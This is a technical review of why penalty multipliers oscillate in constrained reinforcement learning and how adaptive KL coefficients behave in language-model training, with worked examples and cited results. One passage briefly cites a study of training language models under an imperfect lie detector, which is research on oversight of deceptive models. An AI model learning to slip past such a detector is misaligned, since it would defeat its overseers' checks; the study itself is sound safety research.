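At ω_o = 1, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01. The PID baseline used OmniSafe's defaults of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. Zhang and colleagues adapt ω_o during training using changes in the observed cost, so the actual gains varied. Even so, a comparison with default PID doesn't separate the benefit of estimating drift from that of higher integral and derivative gains.

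### Typical gains from ADRC

Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match a single PPO setting in a task where a racing car drives to a goal. The same ADRC measurements appear in the appendix under a different task and learning algorithm, so the comparison behind the reported reductions may contain an error.

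The full results, summarised in the table below, give a better idea of the usual gain. They cover eight tasks with car and racing-car robots, with five runs per method. TRPO is a close relative of PPO, while DDPG and TD3 also learn from experience stored from older policies. Positive numbers mean fewer violations.

| Learning algorithm | Median reduction, PID vs. standard | Median reduction, ADRC vs. PID | Range, ADRC vs. PID |
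|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4% | 34% | 17% to 60% |
| TRPO | 18% | 33% | 8% to 56% |
| DDPG | 0% | 3% | −29% to 28% |
| TD3 | −2% | 5% | −23% to 50% |

ADRC had fewer violations than PID in all eight tasks under both PPO and TRPO. That consistency is better evidence than the result of any single task. In the racing-car goal task under PPO, for example, the violation rate was 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC, but the standard deviations were 25 and 22 percentage points. The gains with DDPG and TD3 were usually small, possibly because a policy trained on old data responds more slowly to a new λ, which would reduce the benefit of a faster penalty.

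PID barely helped PPO with these default gains, and in two of the eight tasks it had clearly more violations than the standard update. The K_P/K_I ratio here was 10, much closer to Spoor and colleagues' setting than to Stooke and colleagues' moderate ones. The results of all three studies are consistent with proportional control working only when K_P is large enough relative to K_I, although no single experiment varied that ratio across all of the studies' tasks.

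The violation rate also favours cautious policies. It is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds 25, but the constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy that meets the limit exactly could exceed 25 in about half of its episodes. In a task with a hopping robot, replacing PID with ADRC under TRPO cut the violation rate from 39.3% to 0.9%. However, the average cost also fell from 24.4 to 12.0, about half the limit, and the reward fell by a quarter. With a swimming robot, the violation rate fell from 35% to 11% while the reward rose from 27.7 to 35.7, so caution doesn't explain every improvement.

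Tetteh and Fleming show that a low cost can be misleading unless progress is also measured. In their hardest racing task, no policy completed even one stage of the route in 1,000 test episodes. Average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.98, so the policies with the lowest costs were mostly those that moved least.

Zhang and colleagues removed ADRC's moving target and adaptive observer gain one at a time to find out which part helps. In a button-pressing task under TRPO, the full method had violations in 26% of episodes. Removing either component raised the rate above 70%, compared with 85% for PID and 56% for the standard update. Under PPO, every version had violation rates between 93% and nearly 100% on the same task. In the racing-car goal task under PPO, the rate rose from 33% to 54% without one component and 65% without the other, but the two figures are swapped between two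 tables, so it is unclear which belongs to which component. Both components seem useful, but the experiments don't establish which matters more.

### Why a multiplier for every state oscillates more

All of these methods limit the average cost over whole episodes, so a policy can meet the limit while being reliably unsafe in one rare situation. A state-wise constraint rules this out, but it needs a multiplier network like the one described earlier, which outputs λ(s) for each state s.

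Suppose that state s violates its constraint by g. With separate multipliers and a step size η, the standard update would raise λ(s) by ηg and leave every other multiplier alone. A network instead changes its weights w by ηg∇_wλ(s), which changes the multiplier at another state s′ by approximately

ηg × ∇_wλ(s′)·∇_wλ(s).

If the dot product is 4 at the hazard and 3 at a safe state nearby, a step meant to add 0.1 at the hazard adds 0.4 there and 0.3 at the safe state. The increase at the safe state makes the policy too cautious near hazards. The factor of 4 acts like a larger K_I, which reduces the damping. This factor also varies between states and over time.

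*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) also attributes the oscillation to forgetting. Once the penalty teaches the policy to avoid a hazard, the training data contains fewer examples of it. Updates for other states can then erase the hazard's penalty, and the policy may return to the hazard. This forgetting doesn't affect a single λ, which doesn't store separate penalties for different states.

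The paper's method, ALaM, makes two changes. The first is a quadratic penalty on each state's violation, as in the augmented Lagrangian. If ρ is its weight and F(s) is the violation from state s onwards, the policy faces an effective price of

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

With λ(s) = 0.5, ρ = 2 and F(s) = 0.3, the penalty weight is λ(s) + ρF(s) = 1.1. This higher weight applies to the policy immediately, while the network still outputs 0.5. ALaM raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to 5, if the average violation is too large.

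ALaM also changes how the multiplier network learns. After every 200 policy updates, it takes five small steps to fit the network's output to that effective multiplier. Where this target is above zero, it differs from the current output by ρF(s), so the first step has the same direction as the standard update. If the target then stays fixed, later steps shrink as the output approaches it, whereas the standard update keeps changing the output in proportion to the violation. In safe states where the target is zero, the fit stops at zero instead of pushing the output below it.

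The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per method. The main comparisons used SAC, a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. Both a single λ and a standard multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillations but often reduced return too. When each task's results were rescaled to a common range, ALaM had the highest average return and the lowest average cost over the last 10% of training. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

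The quadratic penalty alone doesn't account for ALaM's results. The most direct evidence is that a version that kept the penalty but updated the network by gradient ascent oscillated more and had higher costs and lower returns. In the goal task, ALaM also assigned larger multipliers to the area around an obstacle as the robot's speed increased, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The standard network assigned high risk almost everywhere at high speed.

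ALaM's safety guarantee is weaker in practice than the state-wise formulation suggests. The theory assumes that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the network can represent every multiplier exactly. In the experiments, the constraint allowed a discounted future cost of 0.1 from each state instead of zero. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a policy could meet that limit and still commit a single violation 230 steps later.

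## Does it help to train the policy fully between penalty updates?

Training the policy fully before each change in λ can remove the oscillation, but only if the policy's cost changes smoothly with λ. Sometimes a small change in λ makes a very different policy the best one, and the cost then keeps jumping across the limit however thoroughly the policy is trained.

### Why convergence proofs keep the multiplier slow

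Spoor and colleagues trace the standard guarantee to a 2005 proof by Borkar, which requires the policy to learn on a faster timescale than the multiplier λ. In the usual formal version, both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's goes to zero. For example, if the policy's step size at update t is 1/t^0.6 and the multiplier's is 1/t, the multiplier's is 1% of the policy's after 100,000 updates. The proof for RCPO, an algorithm Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018, relies on the same separation of timescales.

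The separation helps because it turns a game into an ordinary minimisation problem. If the policy is always the best one for the current λ, the enforcer only has to minimise

D(λ) = the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies π.

For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, so D, the maximum of these lines, is convex. Where only one policy is best, the slope of D is d − J_C for that policy, so the standard multiplier rule is gradient descent on D. The policy and multiplier no longer cycle. In the earlier one-parameter example, a fully trained policy has x = 2 − λ. With a multiplier step of 0.5, x falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and never crosses the limit of 1.

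Training the policy fully between penalty updates prolongs the violation. The earlier minimum for the total excess, λ*/η, assumes one batch of experience per penalty update. If full training takes N batches, λ stays fixed for all of them, so the total is likely to be about N times as large. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that a guarantee about the limit of infinite training allows any amount of overshoot before that limit, and that two-timescale methods are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune.

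### Two policies that never settle

Full training can also fail to converge at all. Suppose there are only two policies to choose from. A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, B has a reward of 4 and a cost of 10, and the cost limit is 25. Their net values, 10 − 40λ and 4 − 10λ, are equal at λ = 0.2, so A is best below 0.2 and B is best above it. With a multiplier step of 0.01, training starts like this:

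| λ | Net value of A | Net value of B | Best policy | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | A | 40 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 2.5 | A | 40 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | −2 | 1 | B | 10 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 2.5 | A | 40 | 0.30 |

From then on, λ alternates between 0.15 and 0.30 forever. The average cost approaches 25, but every other policy exceeds the limit by 15.

A smaller step reduces the swing in λ but not in cost. With a step of 0.001, λ eventually alternates between 0.195 and 0.210, while the cost still alternates between 40 and 10. Training produces A 14 times before it first produces B, compared with twice with the larger step. If the steps shrink towards zero during training, λ converges to 0.2, but the policy keeps switching between A and B.

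This happens because D is V-shaped. L is 10 − 15λ for A and 4 + 15λ for B, so D has its lowest point at λ = 0.2, and its slope is never close to zero. No rule for λ, including PID control, can fix this, because every λ except 0.2 gives a cost of 40 or 10, and at 0.2 all mixtures of A and B tie. Partial training works better here. If the policy changes its probability of choosing A gradually, the game behaves like L = xy, where a proportional term damps the swings.

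The same thing happens in less artificial tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves by coin flip at every step splits its time equally between the three places, which is optimal.

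Because these limits are minimums, each multiplier acts as a bonus for time spent in its region. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the robot stays in the corresponding region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy is equally good, so no setting of the multipliers singles out the right policy. The general reason is that for any fixed λ, at least one of the best policies makes no random choices, but solving a constrained problem often requires randomness.

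### Entropy regularisation smooths the switch

Entropy regularisation makes the best policy change gradually. It adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, to the objective. If the policy chooses A with probability p, then apart from constants it maximises

6p − 30λp + τH(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = sigmoid((6 − 30λ)/τ), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

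The policy now exceeds the limit by 30p − 15, which is zero at p = 1/2 and λ = 0.2. Near that point, p changes by −30/(4τ) per unit of λ, so the excess changes by −225/τ. Each update therefore multiplies a small error in λ by

1 − 225η/τ.

The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2τ/225.

At τ = 1 the threshold is 0.0089, so a step of 0.01 is slightly too large. Each update multiplies small errors in λ by −1.25, so they grow until λ alternates between 0.159 and 0.241, with costs of 33.3 and 16.7. At τ = 2 the threshold is 0.0178, and the same step multiplies small errors by −0.125. Starting from λ = 0, the successive costs are then 38.6, 31.7, 24.7 and 25.0.

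*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for full training. With m limits, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per time step, the guarantee covers multiplier steps up to τ(1 − γ)³/m. The safe step is again proportional to τ, but the guarantee is very conservative for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01 and one limit, it allows a step of only 10⁻⁸. The discounted cost can exceed its limit by at most 100, so λ would need at least a million updates to reach 1, each after full training.

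More entropy allows larger steps but makes the policy worse. Suppose a third policy had a reward of 0 and a cost of 25. At λ = 0.2, its net value would be 7 lower than that of A or B. Raising τ from 2 to 10 would increase how often the regularised policy chooses it from 1.5% to 20%, and lower the average reward from 7 to 5.6. A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect in language-model training, where the fully trained policy has a closed form.

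### How many policy steps are enough?

Lu and colleagues also study training that stops after K policy steps per penalty update. They train the first policy fully, at λ = 0, and start each later policy from the one before. Because λ moves only slightly at each update, the new best policy is nearby, and a few steps are enough to keep up with it. Their bound on the total number of policy steps needed to bring both the violation and the loss of reward down to about ε is roughly

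1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K).

| Policy steps per penalty update (K) | Bound on total policy steps | Increase in the bound when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 11.3 times |
| 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 6.7 times |
| 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 5.2 times |
| Full training | 1/ε² | 4 times |

Most of the theoretical benefit of full training comes from the first few steps, but these steps are much larger than a gradient step in PPO. Each one recomputes the policy in every state from exact values, and in the two-policy example a single step completes the training. So the theorem doesn't show that three PPO steps would be nearly as good as training to the end. Extra policy steps also lower the largest safe K_P.

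### Mixing policies, or making λ an input

If no single policy is satisfactory, a developer can use several. Choosing A or B by a coin flip at the start of each episode gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 25, which is the best possible result. In general, the average-iterate guarantee applies to the mixture of all the policies from training.

With one limit, a mixture of two well-chosen policies can do as well as any larger mixture, because the best trade-offs between reward and cost lie on straight lines between non-random policies. This weakens Lu and colleagues' objection that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy. But the earlier objection to drawing saved models at random still applies, because half of the episodes would use the unsafe policy.

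Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy λ as an extra input. During training, they sample many values of λ and teach the policy the best response to each. After deployment, λ keeps changing with the measured violations, so it tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on each requirement, and the policy changes its behaviour as λ changes.

They prove that, with probability one, the long-run average meets every limit. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between a single measurement and its limit. If each episode counts as one measurement, the shortfall in the two-policy example is at most 0.01 × 15²/2, or about 1.1.

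This also avoids the delay while the policy relearns its response each time λ changes. With ordinary gradient descent-ascent on the robot task, one multiplier passed its switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger. A policy that takes λ as an input switches immediately. In a larger version of the task with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

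The guarantee assumes that the policy has learned the exact best response to every λ. *Saute RL* (2022), which instead adds safety information to the policy's inputs, questions whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the limit with probability one. Even with perfect training, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. That is enough for a patrol robot, which can make up for lost time, but not for avoiding collisions, because each one does immediate damage. The algorithm also requires measuring costs for as long as the policy is in use.

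### Regularised and optimistic updates

Ding and colleagues designed two methods that update the policy and λ together, with the same step size, and whose last iterate converges. One adds entropy to the policy's objective and a quadratic penalty, (μ/2)λ², to the enforcer's. The penalty gives λ the curvature that it otherwise lacks, and the multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C − d)).

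λ now leaks a little at every update. It can rest above zero only when J_C − d = μλ, so the final policy slightly exceeds the limit. With μ = 1 and λ near 0.2, the excess would be about 0.2. Ding and colleagues show that training with a slightly stricter limit can remove it. Their bound for this method grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error could take 64 times as many updates.

Their other method uses optimistic updates for both players and adds no regularisation. The error shrinks by a constant factor per update if training episodes can start in any state and all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. But the factor depends on the problem and may be extremely close to 1.

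In a small experiment with a step size of 0.1 for every method, the optimistic method barely oscillated and reached the highest reward. The regularised method oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower reward. A standard multiplier kept oscillating, and its final policy broke the limit. PID control didn't oscillate, but its reward was far below the best, which may be due to the controller gains used as much as to the method itself.

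ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) also relies on optimism. According to Lu and colleagues, its last iterate provably converges, but the proof gives no rate. On a small problem, they compared their own method, taking one policy step per update, with five others, including ReLOAD and Ding and colleagues' regularised method. They tuned all six, and theirs converged fastest and didn't oscillate. They leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

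### SDLA: recomputing the penalty from each batch

SDLA, the method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), works with neural-network policies and drops the running total altogether. After each batch of episodes it solves

λ = b(C̄ + m(λ) − d),

with a floor at zero and a ceiling of 10. C̄ is the average cost in the batch. The term m(λ) is a weighted average cost, in which an episode with reward R and cost C has weight exp(R − λC) at the default settings. An episode that scores 10 points higher counts 22,000 times as much, so m(λ) is often likely to be close to the cost of the single best-scoring episode.

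If every episode has the same cost C, the rule reduces to λ = b(2C − d). With the default b = 0.1 and a limit of d = 25, the penalty becomes positive once the cost exceeds 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. SDLA then behaves like a proportional controller aimed at half the limit. It can't build up an excessive penalty, but the final cost need not match the limit. The paper proves that the result is optimal only if b has a particular value, which depends on the unknown λ*.

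A smooth rule for λ also doesn't stop the switching between A and B. The default settings give λ = 5.5 after A and λ = 0 after B, so the policies keep alternating. If b is below 0.0036, λ never reaches 0.2 and the policy stays at A. The paper's convergence theorem therefore requires entropy regularisation and a limit on the combined sensitivity, so that a slight change in λ leads, through the policy's response, to a smaller change in λ at the next update. The theorem covers only policies that store separate probabilities for every state.

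The experiments used PPO and SAC, with five SDLA runs per setting. On two simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25, SDLA broke the limit much less often during training than a standard multiplier:

| Robot and method | Updates over the limit | Average excess | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, standard | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.008 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.087 |
| Walker2d, standard | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.012 |
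| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.115 |

SDLA's λ moved about ten times as far per update, so a faster response may account for part of the improvement. In an ablation, one variant also started its penalty at half the limit and moved λ by similar amounts, but it used only m(λ), without the plain average cost. It broke the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant, which suggests that the plain average matters and that speed and an early start aren't the whole explanation. The paper doesn't test a rule that uses the plain average alone, so it is unclear whether the exponential weighting helps.

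The comparison with PID control comes from HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three difficulty levels in which the policy sees only camera images. SDLA was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. PID control met the limit in nine settings and exceeded it by at most about 5% in the other nine. SDLA also earned more reward than PID control in 17 settings.

The largest gain is hard to attribute to the multiplier rule. In one task, SDLA's reward was 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID control and 9.7 for PPO with no penalty. The penalty may have helped exploration, but the baseline results came from archived runs, so differences in training set-up could also have contributed.

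## Can adaptive KL control in language-model training oscillate?

The KL coefficient β is a penalty weight, so a rule that adjusts it during training can overshoot for the same reasons as a rule that adjusts λ. In theory, the common rules can oscillate, and one of them can do so forever. Published accounts of training runs rarely include enough detail to show whether this happens in practice. The risk depends largely on which KL divergence the rule controls.

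### Two divergences and two rules

The older rule limits how far the policy moves in a single update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, penalised the divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. They found it hard to choose one β that worked across problems, or even throughout one run. After each update they therefore measured the average divergence D and changed β for the next one:

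- If D is above 1.5 times the target, double β.
- If D is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- Otherwise leave β alone.

Each measurement starts afresh, because the new policy becomes the starting point for the next update.

Ziegler and colleagues instead controlled the divergence from a frozen reference model, which builds up over the whole run. Their rule is

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2,

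β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

With a target of 10 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), a measured KL of either 12 or 30 nats raises β by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text, but kept β fixed for summarisation.

They called this rule a proportional controller in log space, because each change in β is proportional to the error. In the terms used for λ, however, it is integral control. Taking logarithms gives

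log β_{t+1} ≈ log β_t + 0.1e_t,

so log β is a running total of past errors. The doubling rule also keeps a running total, in steps of ln 2. Neither rule has a term that responds directly to the current error, which is what damped the swings in λ.

Both rules also push KL toward the target from above and below, whereas a cost limit only sets a maximum. β keeps falling while KL is below the target, which lets the policy drift further even for tiny gains in reward.

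### When doubling and halving never settles

Suppose moving the policy a distance x in one update gains gx in reward and produces a divergence of x²/2. With a penalty coefficient β, a fully optimised update maximises gx − βx²/2, so x = g/β and the divergence is g²/(2β²). Doubling β cuts the divergence of the next update to a quarter, and halving β quadruples it.

| First reading (multiple of target) | Later readings | Outcome |
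|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | β never changes |
| 1.6 | 0.4, 1.6, 0.4 | Cycles forever |
| 2.4 | 0.6, 2.4, 0.6 | Cycles forever |
| 3.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Settles after one correction |
| 8 | 2, 0.5, 2 | Cycles forever |

The rule leaves β unchanged when the measured KL is between 0.67 and 1.5 times the target, a range that spans a factor of 2.25. Each correction changes the KL by a factor of 4, so it can jump over that range. On a logarithmic scale, the range covers ln 2.25/ln 4, or 58.5%, of a jump. If starting points are spread evenly on that scale, 58.5% of them settle in the range and the other 41.5% end in a cycle.

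A wider range or smaller corrections would prevent the cycle. skrl's documentation page *KL Adaptive* describes a related rule for robot learning that adjusts the policy's learning rate instead of β. By default, the rule leaves the learning rate alone while KL is within a factor of 2 of the target, and otherwise changes it by a factor of 1.5. If KL grows with the square of the learning rate, each correction changes KL by a factor of 2.25, which is too small to jump over a tolerated range that spans a factor of 4.

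Schulman and colleagues reported that large deviations from the target were rare, that β adjusted quickly, and that the results were not very sensitive to the factors of 1.5 and 2. One likely reason is that in practice each update stops after a few passes over the batch, well before the policy is fully optimised, so the divergence depends less strongly on β. If the divergence were proportional to 1/β instead of 1/β², a correction would change the reading by a factor of only 2, and the cycle could not occur. A mild cycle might also go unnoticed, because readings of 1.6 and 0.4 average exactly 1 and the policy only alternates between a step of one length and a step half as long.

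"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that adapting β, the weight on the KL penalty, made little difference on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best fixed β scored 0.72. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, scored 0.82. Most language-model training has since used some form of clipping to limit individual updates.

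### Why drift from the reference responds late

The policy's KL divergence from a frozen reference depends on all earlier updates, because each update starts from where the previous one left the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, without a penalty, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. That is consistent with a policy moving away from the reference at a steady speed, since KL grows roughly with the square of the distance. A change in β alters the speed at once, but the accumulated KL takes many updates to respond.

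A small model shows the effect. Let x be the policy's distance from the reference, scaled so that KL is x² times the target, and let b be β divided by its correct value. At each update, x changes by

a(1 − bx),

where a is the share of the remaining gap that the policy closes per update when β is correct. With Ziegler and colleagues' rule, the damping ratio near the target is √(a/0.8). If the policy closes 1% of the gap per update, the ratio is 0.11, and each swing is about 70% as large as the last.

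The start of training makes the oscillation worse because KL is zero at first, so the rule lowers β by 2% per update. A run that starts with the correct β and a = 0.01 goes roughly as follows.

| Update | KL (multiple of target) | β (multiple of correct value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 115 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 210 | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| 280 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 315 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 415 | 1.3 | 0.88 |

By the time KL first reaches the target, β has fallen to about a ninth of its correct value. If the policy closes 10% of the gap per update instead, the first peak is only about 1.4 times the target. With β held at its correct value, KL rises to the target without crossing it. A simple precaution would therefore be to keep β fixed until KL first nears the target.

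In this model, clipping the error greatly reduces windup, because β would otherwise fall by 10% per update at the start. But clipping also slows recovery, since β rises by only 2% per update even when KL is far too high.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured *a* for a large language model. Ziegler and colleagues' style runs used 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, so swings like these would have had time to die out before training ended.

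### Noisy and negative readings

A language model can produce too many texts to compute its KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it, usually by applying the definition of KL to a sample of answers. According to *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), this estimate is right on average but varies a great deal and can be negative, although the true divergence cannot.

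In the earlier example with two answers and a true divergence of 0.37, a single-sample estimate is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise. After a negative estimate, the doubling rule would halve β, as if the policy had barely moved, while Ziegler and colleagues' clipped rule would lower β by only 2%.

The clip also limits the effect of high readings. Without it, one reading at 50 times the target would multiply β by 5.9. But if most readings miss the target by more than 20%, the clipped update depends mainly on whether a reading is too high or too low, and not on how far off it is. β then settles where high and low readings are about equally common, so the median reading is held at the target rather than the mean reading. When a few readings are extremely high, the average divergence could be well above the target.

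Other estimators are never negative, but they have drawbacks. Let r be the reference's probability of a sampled answer divided by the policy's. The standard estimator is k1 = −ln r, and the alternatives are k2 = ½(ln r)² and k3 = r − 1 − ln r. Like k1, k3 is correct on average, and it usually varies less. But because k3 contains r itself, it becomes very large when the policy gives a sampled answer far less probability than the reference does. If ln r is 10, then k1 is −10, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000.

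*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared two estimators of KL divergence, k2 and k3, in diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. The k3 estimate and its gradient had rare, extreme spikes that derailed training, while the k2 estimate stayed smooth. The spikes came from instability in the estimated likelihoods of whole sequences, which k3 magnifies exponentially. An adaptive β could prolong the effect of such a spike by keeping the penalty high after the KL estimate has returned to normal.

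The estimator also affects how β changes the policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that k3 gives a biased gradient whether the penalty is part of the reward or a separate loss term. The latter is common in implementations of GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. When the samples come from an older policy, every configuration in the paper gives a biased gradient. A controller relies on a higher β reducing KL by a reasonably predictable amount, and a biased gradient makes that less certain.

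Even with a constant β, changing the method of combining KL across tokens can destabilise training. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compared several fixed-coefficient KL penalties. Summing the KL over all tokens penalised long attempts more than short ones, and with β = 0.25 training became unstable and ended early. Averaging over tokens removed the dependence on length, but β = 0.25 then had almost no effect, and β = 50 suppressed learning. A controller tuned for one method would have the wrong gain for the other.

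### Smoothing and PID control

Averaging successive KL measurements reduces noise but adds lag, which makes an accumulating controller more likely to oscillate. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* presents an estimator that reduces noise without adding lag. It replaces each sampled token's log ratio with the average log ratio over every token the policy could have produced at that point. Its variance is never higher than the standard estimator's, and in sentiment-control tests, the corresponding gradient estimate made training more stable.

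Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, combines smoothing with PID control. Pixelis is a vision-language model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools, such as one that zooms in or tracks an object. Zhou's controller aims for a KL of 0.15 per token and updates β in four steps:

1. Smooth the KL with a moving average that keeps 90% of its old value.
2. Compute the error e, the smoothed KL minus 0.15, normally divided by 0.15.
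3. Add e to a running total I, which must stay between −5 and 5.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.30e + 0.05I + 0.10(e − previous e), and keep the result between 0.001 and 100.

Zhou calls the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D, but because the rule multiplies β, each term is integrated once more than its name suggests. The "proportional" term accumulates in log β, so it acts as integral control. The "integral" term is summed twice, which adds still more lag. Only the "derivative" term acts as proportional control, so it provides the damping. Raising K_P to damp an oscillation could easily make it worse.

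In the model above, without smoothing, Zhou's gains damp the swings only if the policy closes more than about 14% of the gap per update. With a slower policy, the swings would grow until the caps on I and β contained them. To avoid a sudden jump in β, Zhou also switches the derivative term off for the first 100 steps, which removes the damping while KL is climbing towards the target. But Zhou reports choosing the gains to keep overshoot below 10%, so the real policy may respond faster than the slow one in the example.

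*Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) adds PID terms to the previous KL coefficient when training a controller for dairy farms, so the same relabelling applies. The paper reports smoother convergence.

In training that mixes imitation of worked examples with reinforcement learning, *GAC* (2026) uses a controller that adjusts a mixing coefficient instead of β. The controller does nothing while the smoothed KL stays within a set band around the target. Outside the band, its correction is proportional to the relative error, so it is small near the edge. The doubling rule, by contrast, makes a full correction as soon as the measured KL leaves the tolerated range.

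### What recent runs show

There is little direct evidence that a KL controller causes oscillation. In the runs below, KL stays near its target or β changes a great deal, but none of them included the tests described earlier for λ, such as freezing the penalty weight, to check whether the controller causes repeated swings.

Zhou's clearest result comes from continued training on unlabelled test questions. Over 8,000 updates, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%, the median KL was about 0.16, and 95% of readings were below about 0.19. Without KL control, KL exceeded 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that the policy needed KL control, but it doesn't show that β had to adapt, because the experiment didn't include a fixed β. Zhou also warns that this stage may oscillate when the data change abruptly.

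The reference in that stage is a moving average of the policy, keeping 99% of its old weights at each update. KL from this reference mostly measures movement over about the last hundred updates, so it builds up much less than KL from a frozen model. On its own, a penalty on this KL would let the policy drift any distance from its starting point, as long as the drift was slow. Zhou's supplement mentions a separate cap of 0.2 on the divergence from the frozen starting model.

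*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies training with a lie detector that misses some lies. Earlier work had fixed β at 0.1, but the same β produced different divergences in models of different sizes, so the paper used PID control to adjust β and hold KL at 0.15. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, β had a median of 0.13 and a mean of 0.23, but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76.

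The maximum β is about 60 times the median. Given the low mean, β can't have been near that maximum for more than about 2% of the run. The controller therefore raised β sharply at least once, but these statistics fit a single early spike as well as several short ones, so they don't show that it cycled. The paper's main findings also held with a fixed coefficient.

A β that rises and falls isn't necessarily a fault. In *LLMZero* (2026), language-model agents designed training schedules with new settings for each phase. The best schedules changed the KL coefficient in 12 of 13 transitions and reversed its direction on three of four tasks. They tightened the penalty when training became unstable and relaxed it afterwards. The paper suggests that regularisation settings should be free to oscillate, but it bases this on the schedules that worked best, not on a comparison that isolates the reversals.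 The changes also happened between phases, so they provide little evidence about a controller that reacts to every batch.

KL can also fluctuate without a controller. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models shows a healthy run with no KL penalty (β = 0) in which reward climbed while KL rose and then fluctuated, so a fluctuating KL curve alone doesn't show that the adaptive rule is the cause.

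### Fixed and absent penalties

Fixing β removes the feedback loop but gives less control over the final divergence. If rewards under the reference model followed a normal distribution with variance 1, a fully trained policy would have a KL of 1/(2β²), which is 8 nats for β = 0.25 and 50 for β = 0.1. This formula doesn't hold exactly for real rewards, and training usually stops early, which helps explain why Ziegler and colleagues' runs with the same β ended at different divergences. An adaptive β is most useful for experiments that have to compare models at the same KL.

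Lambert describes a move from adaptive coefficients to small fixed ones, and in many recent recipes to none. TRL, a widely used training library, once had a class for Ziegler and colleagues' controller, but its developers deleted it in a rewrite. Another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05. GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, three 2026 recipes for tool-using models, have no KL penalty. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, also set the coefficient to zero when training a model to write fast GPU code, so that the model could move freely away from its starting point. These examples show a clear trend among reasoning and tool-using models, though they don't cover the whole field.

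The main argument for dropping the penalty is that it can slow learning for little benefit when the reward is hard to exploit. A test that runs the model's code is usually harder to exploit than a reward model fitted to human preferences. In *AGPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics scored 77.2% on the MATH benchmark with β = 0, 76.8% with β = 0.0005 and 76.3% with β = 0.001. The differences are small, but single-attempt accuracy followed the same order on four other mathematics benchmarks.

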